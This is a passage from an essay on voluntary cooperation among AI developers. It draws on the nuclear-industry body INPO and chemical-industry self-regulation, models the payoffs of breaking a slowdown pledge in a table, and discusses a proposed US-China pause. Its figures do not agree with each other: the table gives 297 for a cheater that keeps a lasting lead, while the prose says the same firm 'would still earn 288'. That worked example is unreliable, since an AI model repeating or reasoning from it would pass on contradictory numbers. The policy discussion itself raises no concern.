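Neither plan includes INPO's most distinctive feature, the meeting at which executives see one another's grades. AI developers could hardly send engineers into one another's laboratories as utilities do, because the visitors would learn how to build a competing model. A neutral inspector could instead tell every company whether all of them were within an agreed limit, which is almost all a conditional cooperator needs, without revealing how close any company was to the limit or how its models worked.

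The inspector would also need some way to act on a bad result. Peach Bottom kept running after INPO gave it the worst grade, and the regulator had to shut it down. No American AI developer needs a federal license to train a model, and a company could leave a voluntary body at any time. In its original form, SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would instead have rewarded developers certified by state-approved private bodies with some protection from lawsuits. Such a reward would attract members, but some would join only for the protection.

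### Few developers and a very large prize

The AI industry has some advantages for voluntary cooperation that the chemical industry lacked. A handful of companies build the most capable models, far fewer than belonged to Responsible Care. Their executives know one another. Researchers, journalists and employees watch the companies closely, and the employees often talk about what they see. In such a small group, each company's restraint makes a visible difference, and a company that breaks its word can expect the others to find out eventually.

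How well the threat of retaliation deters a developer from breaking a commitment depends on how soon its rivals find out and how much of its gain it can keep. Suppose two developers promise to hold back for 24 months, and each earns 10 units a month while both do. If one secretly races ahead, it earns 15 a month until the other notices. After that, both race and each earns 6 a month.

| | Cheat's total over 24 months |
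|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 240 |
| Caught after 3 months | 171 |
| Caught after 12 months | 252 |
| Caught after 3 months, but keeps a lasting lead (12 a month) | 297 |

Cheating is unprofitable if the rival notices within about ten months, so good inspection could sustain the agreement. But if a few months' head start gives the cheating firm a lasting lead, even immediate detection doesn't deter it, because it would still earn 288. The second case may be more realistic for AI, since developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. A chemical company that skimped on pollution control saved money, but this didn't make it progressively better at making chemicals.

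Foreign rivals make the problem worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, American companies would have to choose between speeding up and falling behind even if they cooperated perfectly with one another. Lifland proposes pausing first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

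That is a conditional cooperator's strategy applied to countries. Amodei rejects its first step because he considers a pause infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He supports seeking an agreement with China, but only a government can conduct those talks, and Trump has shown little interest. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but when asked about going further, Trump replied, "Why would I want to do anything?"
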